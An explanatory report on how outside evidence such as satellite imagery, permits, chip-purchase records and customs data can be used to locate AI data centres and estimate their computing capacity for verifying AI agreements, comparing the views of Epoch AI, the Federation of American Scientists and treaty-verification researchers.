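# Financial records and satellite imagery as evidence about AI computing capacity

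## What there is to verify, and what can be seen from outside

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers on which companies train AI models and run them for customers. What the owners say about these sites matters to investors, neighbours, rival firms and foreign governments, most of whom will never get inside one. They have to rely on outside evidence, which someone can gather without entering the site or reading its computers. This evidence includes satellite images, permits, company accounts, customs data, procurement notices and payment records.

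Arms control has relied on this kind of evidence since the early 1970s. Its use for computing is far more recent, and much of the public work comes from outside government. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of large AI data centres. The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes guides to reading satellite images of nuclear sites, has begun publishing similar guides for data centres.

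### The claims someone may want checked

Four kinds of claim come up, and they need different evidence:

1. A state or company has declared all of its large sites.
2. A particular site has the computing capacity that its owner states.
3. A named firm owns the site, or uses it.
4. No training run (the long computation that produces a model) passed a set size.

One image of an unlisted data centre can disprove the claim that every site is declared, but no number of images can prove it, because the claim covers a whole territory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also reports that no comprehensive public database of locations exists, so a checker has no reference list to start from. Stated capacity is easier to test because it concerns one known place at one time. Who owns and uses a site depends on contracts. AI developers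 such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that the arrangement at a given site is often secret.

A limit on training runs is the hardest to check, because a run happens inside machines and the building looks the same afterwards. Policymakers still care about training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk from the resulting system, and they cite the European Union's AI Act among the policies that focus on it. They treat finding the chips as a separate problem from showing that known chips are not doing a large run.

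Owners who have a duty to report their data centres can cheat in two ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, requires declarations to be correct and complete. A declaration is incomplete if it leaves out a data centre that the owner was obliged to report. It is incorrect if it misdescribes a data centre, for example by stating half its real capacity or naming the wrong user. A checker who knows the location of a misdescribed site can buy a high-resolution image and look up its permits, but an undeclared site must first be found. The paper also considers undeclared clusters of chips inside known data centres, where there may be no new site to find. Where no law or agreement requires reporting, an unannounced site is private rather than undeclared.

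### Why computing on this scale leaves traces

Packing AI chips closely together concentrates the heat they produce. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about 10. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that air alone cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers big enough to see from orbit. AI data centres also need a lot of electricity, land, labour and money. Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers on it in July 2025. Epoch AI expects it to cost $32 billion and to need about as much power as Seattle.

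These traces are weaker at smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual visual signs. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to break an agreement would use distributed training, in which many modest sites work together on one model. Companies, however, are so far building bigger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

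### From an order for chips to a running model

Each step on the way to a finished model leaves some record or image outside the site, and each record leaves something open.

| Step | Record or image | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company raises money and orders AI chips | Accounts, procurement notices, bank payments | Which site will get the chips |
| The chips cross a border | Import and export records | Where they end up; chips made at home never appear |
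| The builder secures land and permission | Building, water and air-quality permits; tax agreements | Whether the plans will change |
| Contractors clear land and put up buildings | Satellite images, including free ones at low resolution | What will go inside |
| Contractors install power and cooling | Sharp images of substations, generators and chillers; grid operators' notices of new demand | How much of the equipment is in use |
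| Technicians install the chips and switch them on | Thermal images, electricity consumption | The number and type of chips |
| The developer trains a model | At best, the pattern of power use | The size and purpose of the computation |
| The developer releases the model | The product and what the company publishes about it | Models that the developer keeps private |

The evidence is richest in the middle of this chain. Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite to date when land is cleared and roofs are closed. It then buys images at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, counts the fans on cooling units, and uses the count to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. Permits add details that the images don't show, such as the rated output of each backup generator and the number of buildings still to come. Satellite images cannot track the chips once they are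 indoors.

The steps overlap in time. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters use about three months after it is sold, and puts construction time at Abilene at around two years. Bare earth at a site like Abilene therefore gives earlier warning than a chip sale does. The lead can be much shorter, though. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

### The units

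An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 working on 8-bit numbers, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that speed because it assumes a mode called sparsity, which most work does not use, so Epoch AI halves the figure. Taking one chip's speed from the data sheet and another's from Epoch AI therefore introduces a factor-of-two error.

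A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on about 100,000 H100e.

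No chip works at its peak all the time. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real workload achieves, and it enters the sum that connects a building to a model:

training FLOP = H100e × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation × seconds

With the Grok 4 figures, the run would take about 29 days at full utilisation and 73 days at 40%, a value chosen only for illustration. At 40%, about 20,000 H100e could finish the run in a year. Outside evidence bears mainly on capacity, the first term in this calculation. Capacity limits what a site could have computed in a given period, but it does not show how much of that capacity the owner used, or for what.

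A data center's power figure can refer to IT power, total facility power or actual consumption. IT power is the most the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Total facility power includes them, and dividing total capacity by IT capacity gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A press release that announces "1,000 megawatts" without specifying which kind may therefore mean 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment or, at a peak PUE of 1.4, about 714. Actual consumption is lower still, typically 60 to 80% of capacity according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. Two accurate documents about the same site can therefore differ by a third or more.

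### Detection and proof

Seeing something suspicious is different from showing that someone broke a rule. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* defines monitoring as the technical ability to observe activity, and verification as a process designed to demonstrate compliance or non-compliance. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, describes how a state gets from monitoring to verification. Treaty language first defines what is allowed. Monitoring systems collect data, analysts sort it and compare sources, and political leaders then evaluate whether the result amounts to a violation. If they think it does, they decide how to respond, which may begin with asking the other side to explain. Woolf calls the evaluation political rather than technical, and describes verification as "almost always a matter of judgment".

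Spotting a row of chillers beside an unlisted data centre building counts as detection. Proving a violation would also require showing that the building holds AI chips, that they exceed the reporting threshold, and that the owner had a duty to report them. Detection can lead towards proof by giving inspectors grounds to ask for access, as it did in one nuclear case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recalls that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after states supplied it with intelligence.

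### Outside evidence among other methods of checking

In arms control, monitoring that a state does without the other side's help is called national technical means. Woolf lists reconnaissance satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, all operating from outside the other country's territory, and says the United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty to verify. Inspections, by contrast, exist only where a treaty provides for them. The early agreements had no inspections because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its soil, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Krepon writes that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its companion agreement were the first arms-control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*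 borrows the treaty's wording for a draft agreement on AI, including the promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring.

Wasil and colleagues carried the term over to AI in 2024, in an early scheme that sorts ten methods by whose consent they need.

| Category | Consent needed | Methods | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, shell companies, home-made chips |
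| Access-dependent | The suspected state's | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden hardware, doctored logs |
| Hardware-dependent | That of the states and firms that make the chips | Chip location tracking, automatic reports from chips | Altered firmware, false locations |

Their first category is wider than Woolf's. It includes whistleblowers, who are insiders, and customs and bank records, which a government may hold within its own borders. Outside evidence as defined here overlaps with that category but leaves out whistleblowers and adds permits and published accounts, which anyone can read.

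Wasil and colleagues think national technical means can plausibly detect large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and payments. They think these methods work poorly against software violations and determined efforts to hide. Inspectors could verify capacity better by matching the identifiers on chips to a declared inventory, but they would probably need chips that keep activity logs to catch a forbidden training run. So even inspectors on site may be unable to verify the fourth claim on the list, let alone analysts using satellite images.

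The scheme was a first attempt and is presented as neither systematic nor comprehensive. It sorts methods by consent, which helps a government see what it can start doing without negotiations but is less useful for judging whether a set of methods covers every way to cheat. Baker and colleagues organised their later scheme around that second problem. It relies on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers appear only as supplements, because each is either narrow or open to evasion.

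Baker and colleagues rank some methods higher, but not all of these are available yet. They expect that a cheat could get round the chip-based and device-based ones until research makes substantial progress. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey from December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools unready. He wrote that a treaty to pause training, if signed then, would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on other means, such as inspectors and satellites, to check that they stayed shut.

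## Four views of how much outside evidence can prove

Researchers hold roughly four positions on how much outside evidence can prove, and some are associated with more than one. Lennart Heim, for example, has argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, and he is also an author of the paper by Baker and colleagues, which keeps satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Researchers also differ in whom they expect to monitor. Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists mostly study companies that announce their sites and apply for permits, while Baker and colleagues look for methods that would still work against a state determined to hide a violation.

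### Outsiders can find and measure very large sites

Epoch AI argues that AI data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it. Without that equipment, billions of dollars' worth of computers would overheat. Construction makes secrecy even harder because it involves thousands of workers from several firms, and it is difficult to vet them all. For these reasons, Epoch AI calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, somewhat inapt.

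The same cooling equipment indicates the site's size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced its database, claims that images, permits and hardware specifications together allow estimates of capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". At launch the database covered 13 sites in the United States with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that customers worldwide had received over the previous few years. The database has since grown to 99 sites with 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power.

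One objection is that developers could spread their work over many small sites. Epoch AI replied in November 2025 that companies would probably have no need to do so for at least two years. If the trend at the time continued, the largest training run two years later would use about 2.5 million H100e, about half the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre. This reasoning applies to companies that build wherever it is cheapest and simplest, but a state with a reason to hide its work might accept the extra cost of spreading out.

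The Federation of American Scientists values satellite images mainly because they do not depend on the builder's word. In its report, the federation concedes to sceptics that no image shows a chip, but argues that visible equipment and construction progress still support broad estimates of capacity. Until the roof goes on, an analyst may also be able to see the layout of the foundations and estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

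The federation is much less confident about finding sites than about studying them, and considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, Epoch AI compiled its database by taking candidate sites from public sources and earlier research, then confirming the details with permits, company documents and images. The database therefore shows that outsiders can study sites they have already heard of, but not whether they can find others or how many others exist.

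### A building is weak evidence of the chips inside

Heim and Konstantin Pilz made the sceptical case in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they argued that satellite images reveal little about the spread of computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from the images.

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that it may be hard even to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. On that estimate, a checker who counted every large data centre as an AI site would have greatly overstated a country's AI capacity.

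Even at a known AI site, computing capacity can vary widely for a given power supply. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September 2026, estimates that the site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt supports about 840 H100e in the current estimate and about 2,290 in the projection, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly three. An owner could also replace old chips with new ones without changing the building.

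People who find this argument persuasive tend to look for ways to check from inside. One example is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with seven other proposals, and their tables list its methods as including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, verification mechanisms on the chips and attached to them, and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. The Oxford report includes satellite surveillance for finding hidden sites, but relies on people and equipment in the building to check what known chips are doing.

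Baker and colleagues explain how such equipment might work. A network tap intercepts the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can check whether the traffic fits the work the owner declared. Sensors can instead record physical quantities such as power use. The checker estimates how much computing the whole data centre did, reruns parts of the declared jobs to confirm that they are genuine, and sees whether the jobs add up to the total. If the owner left out a large training run, the declared jobs would not account for all the computing.

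Such a check could reveal things that no photograph can show. But the owner would have to allow the devices on site, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. For now, the sceptics are more convincing about what satellite images miss than about how to replace them.

### Outside evidence is one layer among several

Nuclear inspectors already use satellite images without treating them as conclusive. Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA, whose analysts use the images to assess what states report and to plan inspections. On this view, a method with an obvious weakness is still worth having if another method makes up for it.

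Baker and colleagues give the idea a structure. They divide verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the owner produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
2. Confirm that those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules.
3. Account for all the computing done in known data centres.
4. Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

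Outside evidence is mainly relevant to the fourth task. To cover all the tasks, the paper proposes six layers of verification, three that rely on equipment in or attached to the chips and three that rely on people. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. A cheat would then have to defeat all six, and if one layer failed, the others would still work.

Satellite images, public sources and financial audits remain supplements, but they can make the layers more effective. A state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and that company's employees could then report the project. Putting the data centre underground or disguising it as another kind of facility would probably also cost more and involve more people than building in the open. Similarly, a firm can forge documents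 for a financial audit, but whistleblower programmes make forgery riskier.

The argument relies on secrets being hard to keep when many people are involved, as they have been in AI development so far. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on several models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. They acknowledge that this protection could weaken if a violator restricted the project to a small group of well-vetted people under surveillance, or if AI systems took over much of the work that employees now do.

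### Purchases are easier to follow than buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty should track AI chips rather than data centres. Their first reason is that a state could probably hide the buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use, which they consider too little to stand out. Twenty such clusters would equal the 100,000 H100e that trained Grok 4. Splitting a training run might cost more, but they think a state intent on breaking an agreement could afford a penalty of, say, 30%.

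Chips are also closer than data centres to what the agreement is meant to control. If a treaty required countries to reveal every data centre above 5 megawatts, they would have to list hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks. Most of the sites would contain no AI chips, and any inspectors who got inside would be looking for the chips anyway.

Few companies can make those chips, so a checker has few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If all new chips were controlled from the factory onwards, a checker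 would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Scher and Thiergart expect a covert AI project to be expensive enough to leave a financial trail, and suggest that intelligence agencies look at purchases of chips, raw materials and other data-centre components. An informal proposal from 2026 goes further and adapts a method from anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators combine many small records to uncover a pattern. It would link company registrations, equipment imports, building permits, electricity demand, job advertisements and satellite images in one network. This might reveal a single buyer behind shell companies that split an order for servers between them. The proposal's author calls it raw and took the suggested data sources from a chatbot, so it illustrates the approach but is not evidence that it works.

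Some figures support the emphasis on purchases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. The sites in its database at launch held only about 15% of the world's capacity. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of purchase records, because Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, and because a chip's owner may keep it in any of dozens of buildings. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million belong to owners in China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million. If those chips were roughly as fast as an H100, they would still have ten times the computing capacity used to train Grok 4.

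Much of the case for tracking chips also relies on more than outside evidence, because following every chip from the factory requires cooperation from manufacturers and usually from their governments. Customs and payment records require less cooperation but leave more gaps. Those records have received less attention than satellites in the literature on treaties. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance and two include financial intelligence. Scher and Thiergart themselves want a treaty to monitor both chips and the construction of data centres, but they say that watching data centres may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as under a domestic law.

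### What all four accept

These authors agree on more than their conclusions suggest. None of them disputes that a gigawatt campus in the open is conspicuous, or claims that a satellite can count chips through a roof. Epoch AI, the most confident about detection, concedes that outsiders often do not know who is using the computers in a finished data centre. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one element of verification for future agreements, which is close to what Baker and colleagues propose. The authors also combine sources in practice, because an image without a permit or a company document leaves too much to guesswork.

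All of them also have reason to worry about smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a training run of a given size needs less power over time. If a treaty's limit stays the same, the facilities that could break it become smaller and harder to notice.

### Where they part

Six questions remain in dispute.

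1. **Can outsiders find undeclared sites?** Epoch AI thinks the largest are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even a site of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may look too generic to find without knowing its location. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and think satellites can detect most facilities down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, although they base that limit on a single analysis and assume that the owner is not hiding anything. If the owner is, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of up to 100,000 H100e. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underwater or underground.

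2. **Can they measure capacity?** Part of this dispute is about units. Cooling equipment is evidence of megawatts, while Heim and Pilz wanted to know about chips, and getting from one to the other requires knowing or guessing the chip type. The megawatts are uncertain too: the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site ran from about 200 to 500, against a published 300.

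3. **Are the records complete?** Following purchases works only if nearly all sales leave records that a checker can obtain and trust. Scher and Thiergart take encouragement from the small number of manufacturers. Doubters can point to the million or so chips that may remain unaccounted for, and to the risk of forged documents that Baker and colleagues raise.

4. **Can anyone tell what the chips are doing?** For the Omaha site, Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips but marks Google DeepMind as only a speculative user. Baker and colleagues think that patterns in power use might separate the development of a model from its everyday operation. They consider such patterns too coarse to enforce a rule against a particular kind of development, which is why they want equipment inside.

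5. **Do the sources fail independently?** Adding a source helps most when the trick that defeats one leaves the other intact. A data centre in a disused mine with its own generators could escape both satellite images and the grid operator's records, so having the two would help less than it seems. Sources can also borrow from each other. Epoch AI checks its image-based estimates against companies' public statements, and an estimate adjusted to fit those statements is no longer an independent test of them.

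6. **What may follow from suspicion?** Aerial photographs of Colossus in 2025 showed more gas turbines than xAI's permits allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A treaty dispute would be harder to resolve. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does, or make the refusal itself a breach. Evidence good enough to justify asking for an inspection might then lead to a finding against a state that refused one, even though nobody had seen the chips.

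## Can an undeclared data centre be found from above?

Someone looking for an undeclared data centre may have to search a whole country without knowing whether one exists. Satellites that can cover a country cheaply show little detail, and more detailed imagery is expensive over large areas, so a search would probably have to combine the two.

### What the sensors show

Most satellite images are optical, meaning the camera records sunlight reflected from the ground. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free optical images with pixels as small as 10 metres across. They pass over the same place about every five days, according to *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (2025), which considers using these images to narrow down where unmapped schools might be.

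At this resolution a data hall 300 metres long is 30 pixels long, so an analyst can see cleared land, a new building and a finished roof. Smaller equipment blurs into its surroundings. Epoch AI counted 14 cooling fans, each 5.5 metres across, on one building at Google's Omaha site. Each fan would cover about a quarter of a Sentinel-2 pixel but would be about 18 pixels wide in a 30-centimetre commercial image.

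The Federation of American Scientists says that analysts need images with a resolution of at least 50 centimetres to identify a data centre's main features, and generally sharper than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers. It reports that images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Texas covers roughly 696,000 square kilometres, so even at the lowest price, one set of images of the whole state would cost more than $10 million. A government could pay that, but most researchers can only afford images of places they already suspect. Clouds can also delay a usable image, especially in rainy regions.

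Thermal infrared cameras record heat, which might show whether the machines in a building are running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for concealed sites because the large amount of heat a data centre gives off is hard to hide.

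The most specific claims come from SatVu, a company that sells satellite images. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises images with 3.5-metre pixels that show when a site's cooling switches on, often days or weeks before the owner announces that the site is open. SatVu published this in January, more than two months before it launched its HotSat-2 satellite, and gave no error rates. Each scene covers 16 square kilometres, so covering Texas once would take about 43,500 scenes. The images are therefore better suited to checking a suspicious site than to searching a country.

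Independent evidence on heat also comes from a data centre whose location was already known. In work published on the Pulitzer Center's website, journalists used 25 years of satellite images to show a heat island around the telecoms company Antel's data centre in Pando, Uruguay.

Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites are free, but data centres are harder for a computer to recognise in them than in optical images, as a test described below shows. The table's intervals for Sentinel-1 and for Landsat, an American optical programme, come from *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022).

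| Sensor | Finest pixels | Time between images | Price | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (optical) | 15 m | 16 days | Free | Large clearings |
| Sentinel-2 (optical) | 10 m | About 5 days | Free | Clearings, buildings, roofs |
| Sentinel-1 (radar) | 5 m | 12 days | Free | Large structures, in any weather |
| SatVu (thermal) | 3.5 m | "Near real-time", according to the company | Commercial | Which equipment is giving off heat |
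| Commercial optical | 30 to 50 cm, some finer | To order, if the sky is clear | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Fans, generators, parts of a substation |

### What an AI data centre looks like

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish AI data centres from similar buildings. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. The second is a row of backup generators along the side of the building. These look like plain shipping containers without fans, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. The third is a substation, which brings in power from the grid and in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables.

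Warehouses are the easiest buildings to rule out. They can be as large and flat-roofed as a data hall, but according to the Federation of American Scientists they tend to have only trucks and loading areas around their edges. Factories are harder to rule out because many have their own substations, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling may distinguish them from data centres.

A cryptocurrency mine can have all three features. SatVu illustrates its service with a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and points out its substation, cooling equipment and generators. An ordinary cloud data centre can have them too, so the features are better evidence that a building is full of computers than of what kind of computers they are.

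The features also vary between countries and companies. The federation based its descriptions mainly on large American sites and calls them guidelines rather than strict rules. In China and the United Arab Emirates, substations are often inside a building. Some chillers are also indoors. A substation next to a data hall may serve an unrelated neighbour.

Until late in construction, a data centre may also look much like any other large building going up. The cooling equipment and substations that help distinguish it arrive in the seventh of the federation's eight construction stages, after the roof and outer walls. A sharp image from May 2024 of a future data centre site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units near a housing development, but nothing that would have identified the site's purpose.

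### How Epoch AI found a site in Mississippi

Epoch AI's search of Madison County, Mississippi, shows how an outsider can get from a rumour to a confirmed site.

1. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, and the researchers read that some were in Madison County.
2. They looked at a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land.
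3. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centres.
4. They compared a sharp image of those buildings with an Amazon data centre that they had already identified in Indiana. The designs matched.

Epoch AI says it recognised the buildings quickly, but its researchers had ruled out over 99.9% of the more than 3,000 counties in the United States before they opened an image. They also knew that Amazon was the owner, so they knew what design to look for. Without that information, they would have had to examine far more land and consider every kind of large building on it.

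The same team has made at least one discovery with less help. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. This suggests that an inspector who knows where one data centre is should also look at the land around it.

When images alone fail to locate a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, such as permits, that might give a more precise address. Other researchers also use images mainly to check what they have read. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started with listed addresses and used aerial and satellite images to check whether each one matched a building that could plausibly be a large data centre. Some addresses could point to the wrong building on a campus, and some data centres were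 so new that they might not appear in the available images.

So although Epoch AI is confident about finding the largest sites, its practice fits the Federation of American Scientists' doubts about finding sites from scratch better than one might expect. The federation's reasons are that older images are easier to obtain than new ones, and that a finished site changes little from one image to the next. A site under construction, by contrast, changes over a wide area for months.

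An analyst could search a region by comparing free images taken several months apart, listing every large new clearing, and buying sharp images of only those places. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research and advocacy group, held a public training session on tracking data centres and land use by satellite in February 2026, so non-specialists are already learning to work with such images. This approach would find new sites more readily than old ones, because a data centre finished before the search began would show no change. Neither would one that a company fitted into an existing building.

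### Searching by computer

Nobody can look closely at every large building in a country, so a wide search would need software to pick out candidates. Two figures describe how well such software works. Precision is the share of the sites it flags that really are data centres. Recall is the share of real data centres that it flags. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only when both are high:

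F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this for data centres. The team collected free Sentinel images of 18,756 pieces of infrastructure on seven continents, with each image covering 600 by 600 metres. The labels came from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. The team trained seven existing image-recognition models to sort the images into types, such as airports, power plants and data centres, and tested them on areas outside the training set.

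The best model reached an F1 of 77.6% on data centres. Of the ten types in the results, only airports and train stations scored higher. A model that used only radar images reached 48.8%. The team prepared the radar data differently from how the model's developers did, which may have lowered its score.

The Federation of American Scientists had described automated detection as mostly conceptual, partly because it would need many training images. New results from Guthrie and colleagues weaken that objection a little, because the best model still scored 69.1% on data centres when trained on only 30% of the training images.

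The paper does not give precision and recall for data centres separately. An F1 of 77.6% could come from 96% precision and 65% recall, in which case a regulator would miss about a third of the data centres, or from the reverse, in which case about a third of the leads would be false. Averaged over all ten types, the best model's precision was 61.7% and its recall 56.7%.

A more serious limitation is that every test image was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, so the model only had to identify its type, not find it. The test included no images of empty land, and the types did not include warehouses, factories or cryptocurrency mines, the buildings most likely to be mistaken for data centres in a real search. In a search of a whole country, where such buildings vastly outnumber data centres, precision could be much lower.

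The models also did badly on electrical infrastructure. The best one scored between 27.5% and 46.2% on three kinds of substation and on power plants. This is partly because the test required it to distinguish between kinds of substation that look nearly identical at 10-metre resolution, so it may still be able to detect that a substation is there. Sharper images should help. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) describes a project to train software on 1,389 Google Earth images, in which researchers draw a box by hand around each part of a substation. A system that found data centres from all three features would need similar work on chillers and generators.

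Solar farms give some reason for optimism that searches from above can find unlisted structures. In 2019, *A Global Census of Solar Facilities Using Deep Learning and Remote Sensing* reported a search of more than 48% of the Earth's land, using software followed by checks by hand. It found 68,797 solar sites, and 78% of their estimated generating capacity did not appear in any public database. Guthrie and colleagues found that their models sorted solar farms no more accurately than data centres, with a best F1 of 75.3%. But fewer things look like a field of solar panels than like a large building with a flat roof, and the owners of solar farms have little reason to hide them.

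### How much Epoch AI's database misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It compares the capacity it attributes to the listed sites with a world total that it estimates from chip sales. That interval implies that 21% to 70% of the world's capacity is at sites missing from the database.

In September, Epoch AI estimated that its database, which then had 86 sites, covered 44% of the world's total. It has since added 13 sites, but the estimate has risen by only two percentage points, which is far smaller than the uncertainty. The world's total also grew over those months, so the database had to grow just to keep the same share.

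This percentage is not a detection rate. Epoch AI mostly adds the largest sites first and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so it may not have reached a missing site yet or may have chosen to exclude it. The percentage is also weak evidence of what satellite images can reveal, because most of the sites came from public sources.

Some of the gaps, though, are sites that a search from above would also struggle to find. Epoch AI says there are many data centres under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of AI computing capacity. Many attract no press coverage, and some share a building with other businesses. The newsletter Slow Boring describes two small data centres in a strip mall in Loudoun, with a Greek restaurant and a concrete coatings firm between them. Some sites under 100 megawatts could also be important individually. At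 the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10,000 H100e for every 10 megawatts, a site just below that size could hold almost as much computing capacity as xAI used to train Grok 4.

An analyst who relied on cooling equipment to find AI sites would miss Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI says that one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. An analyst who knows the company's designs can still recognise them, as happened in Madison County, but only when the owner builds to a pattern the analyst has seen before. Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become less practical as AI chips draw more power in the same space.

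Coverage is also uneven between countries. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. A permit can confirm that a building is a suspected data centre and identify its owner. Rules on publishing permits differ widely, and in countries that publish few, an analyst may find a likely building but have no way to confirm what it is. Epoch AI has started to correct the imbalance by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

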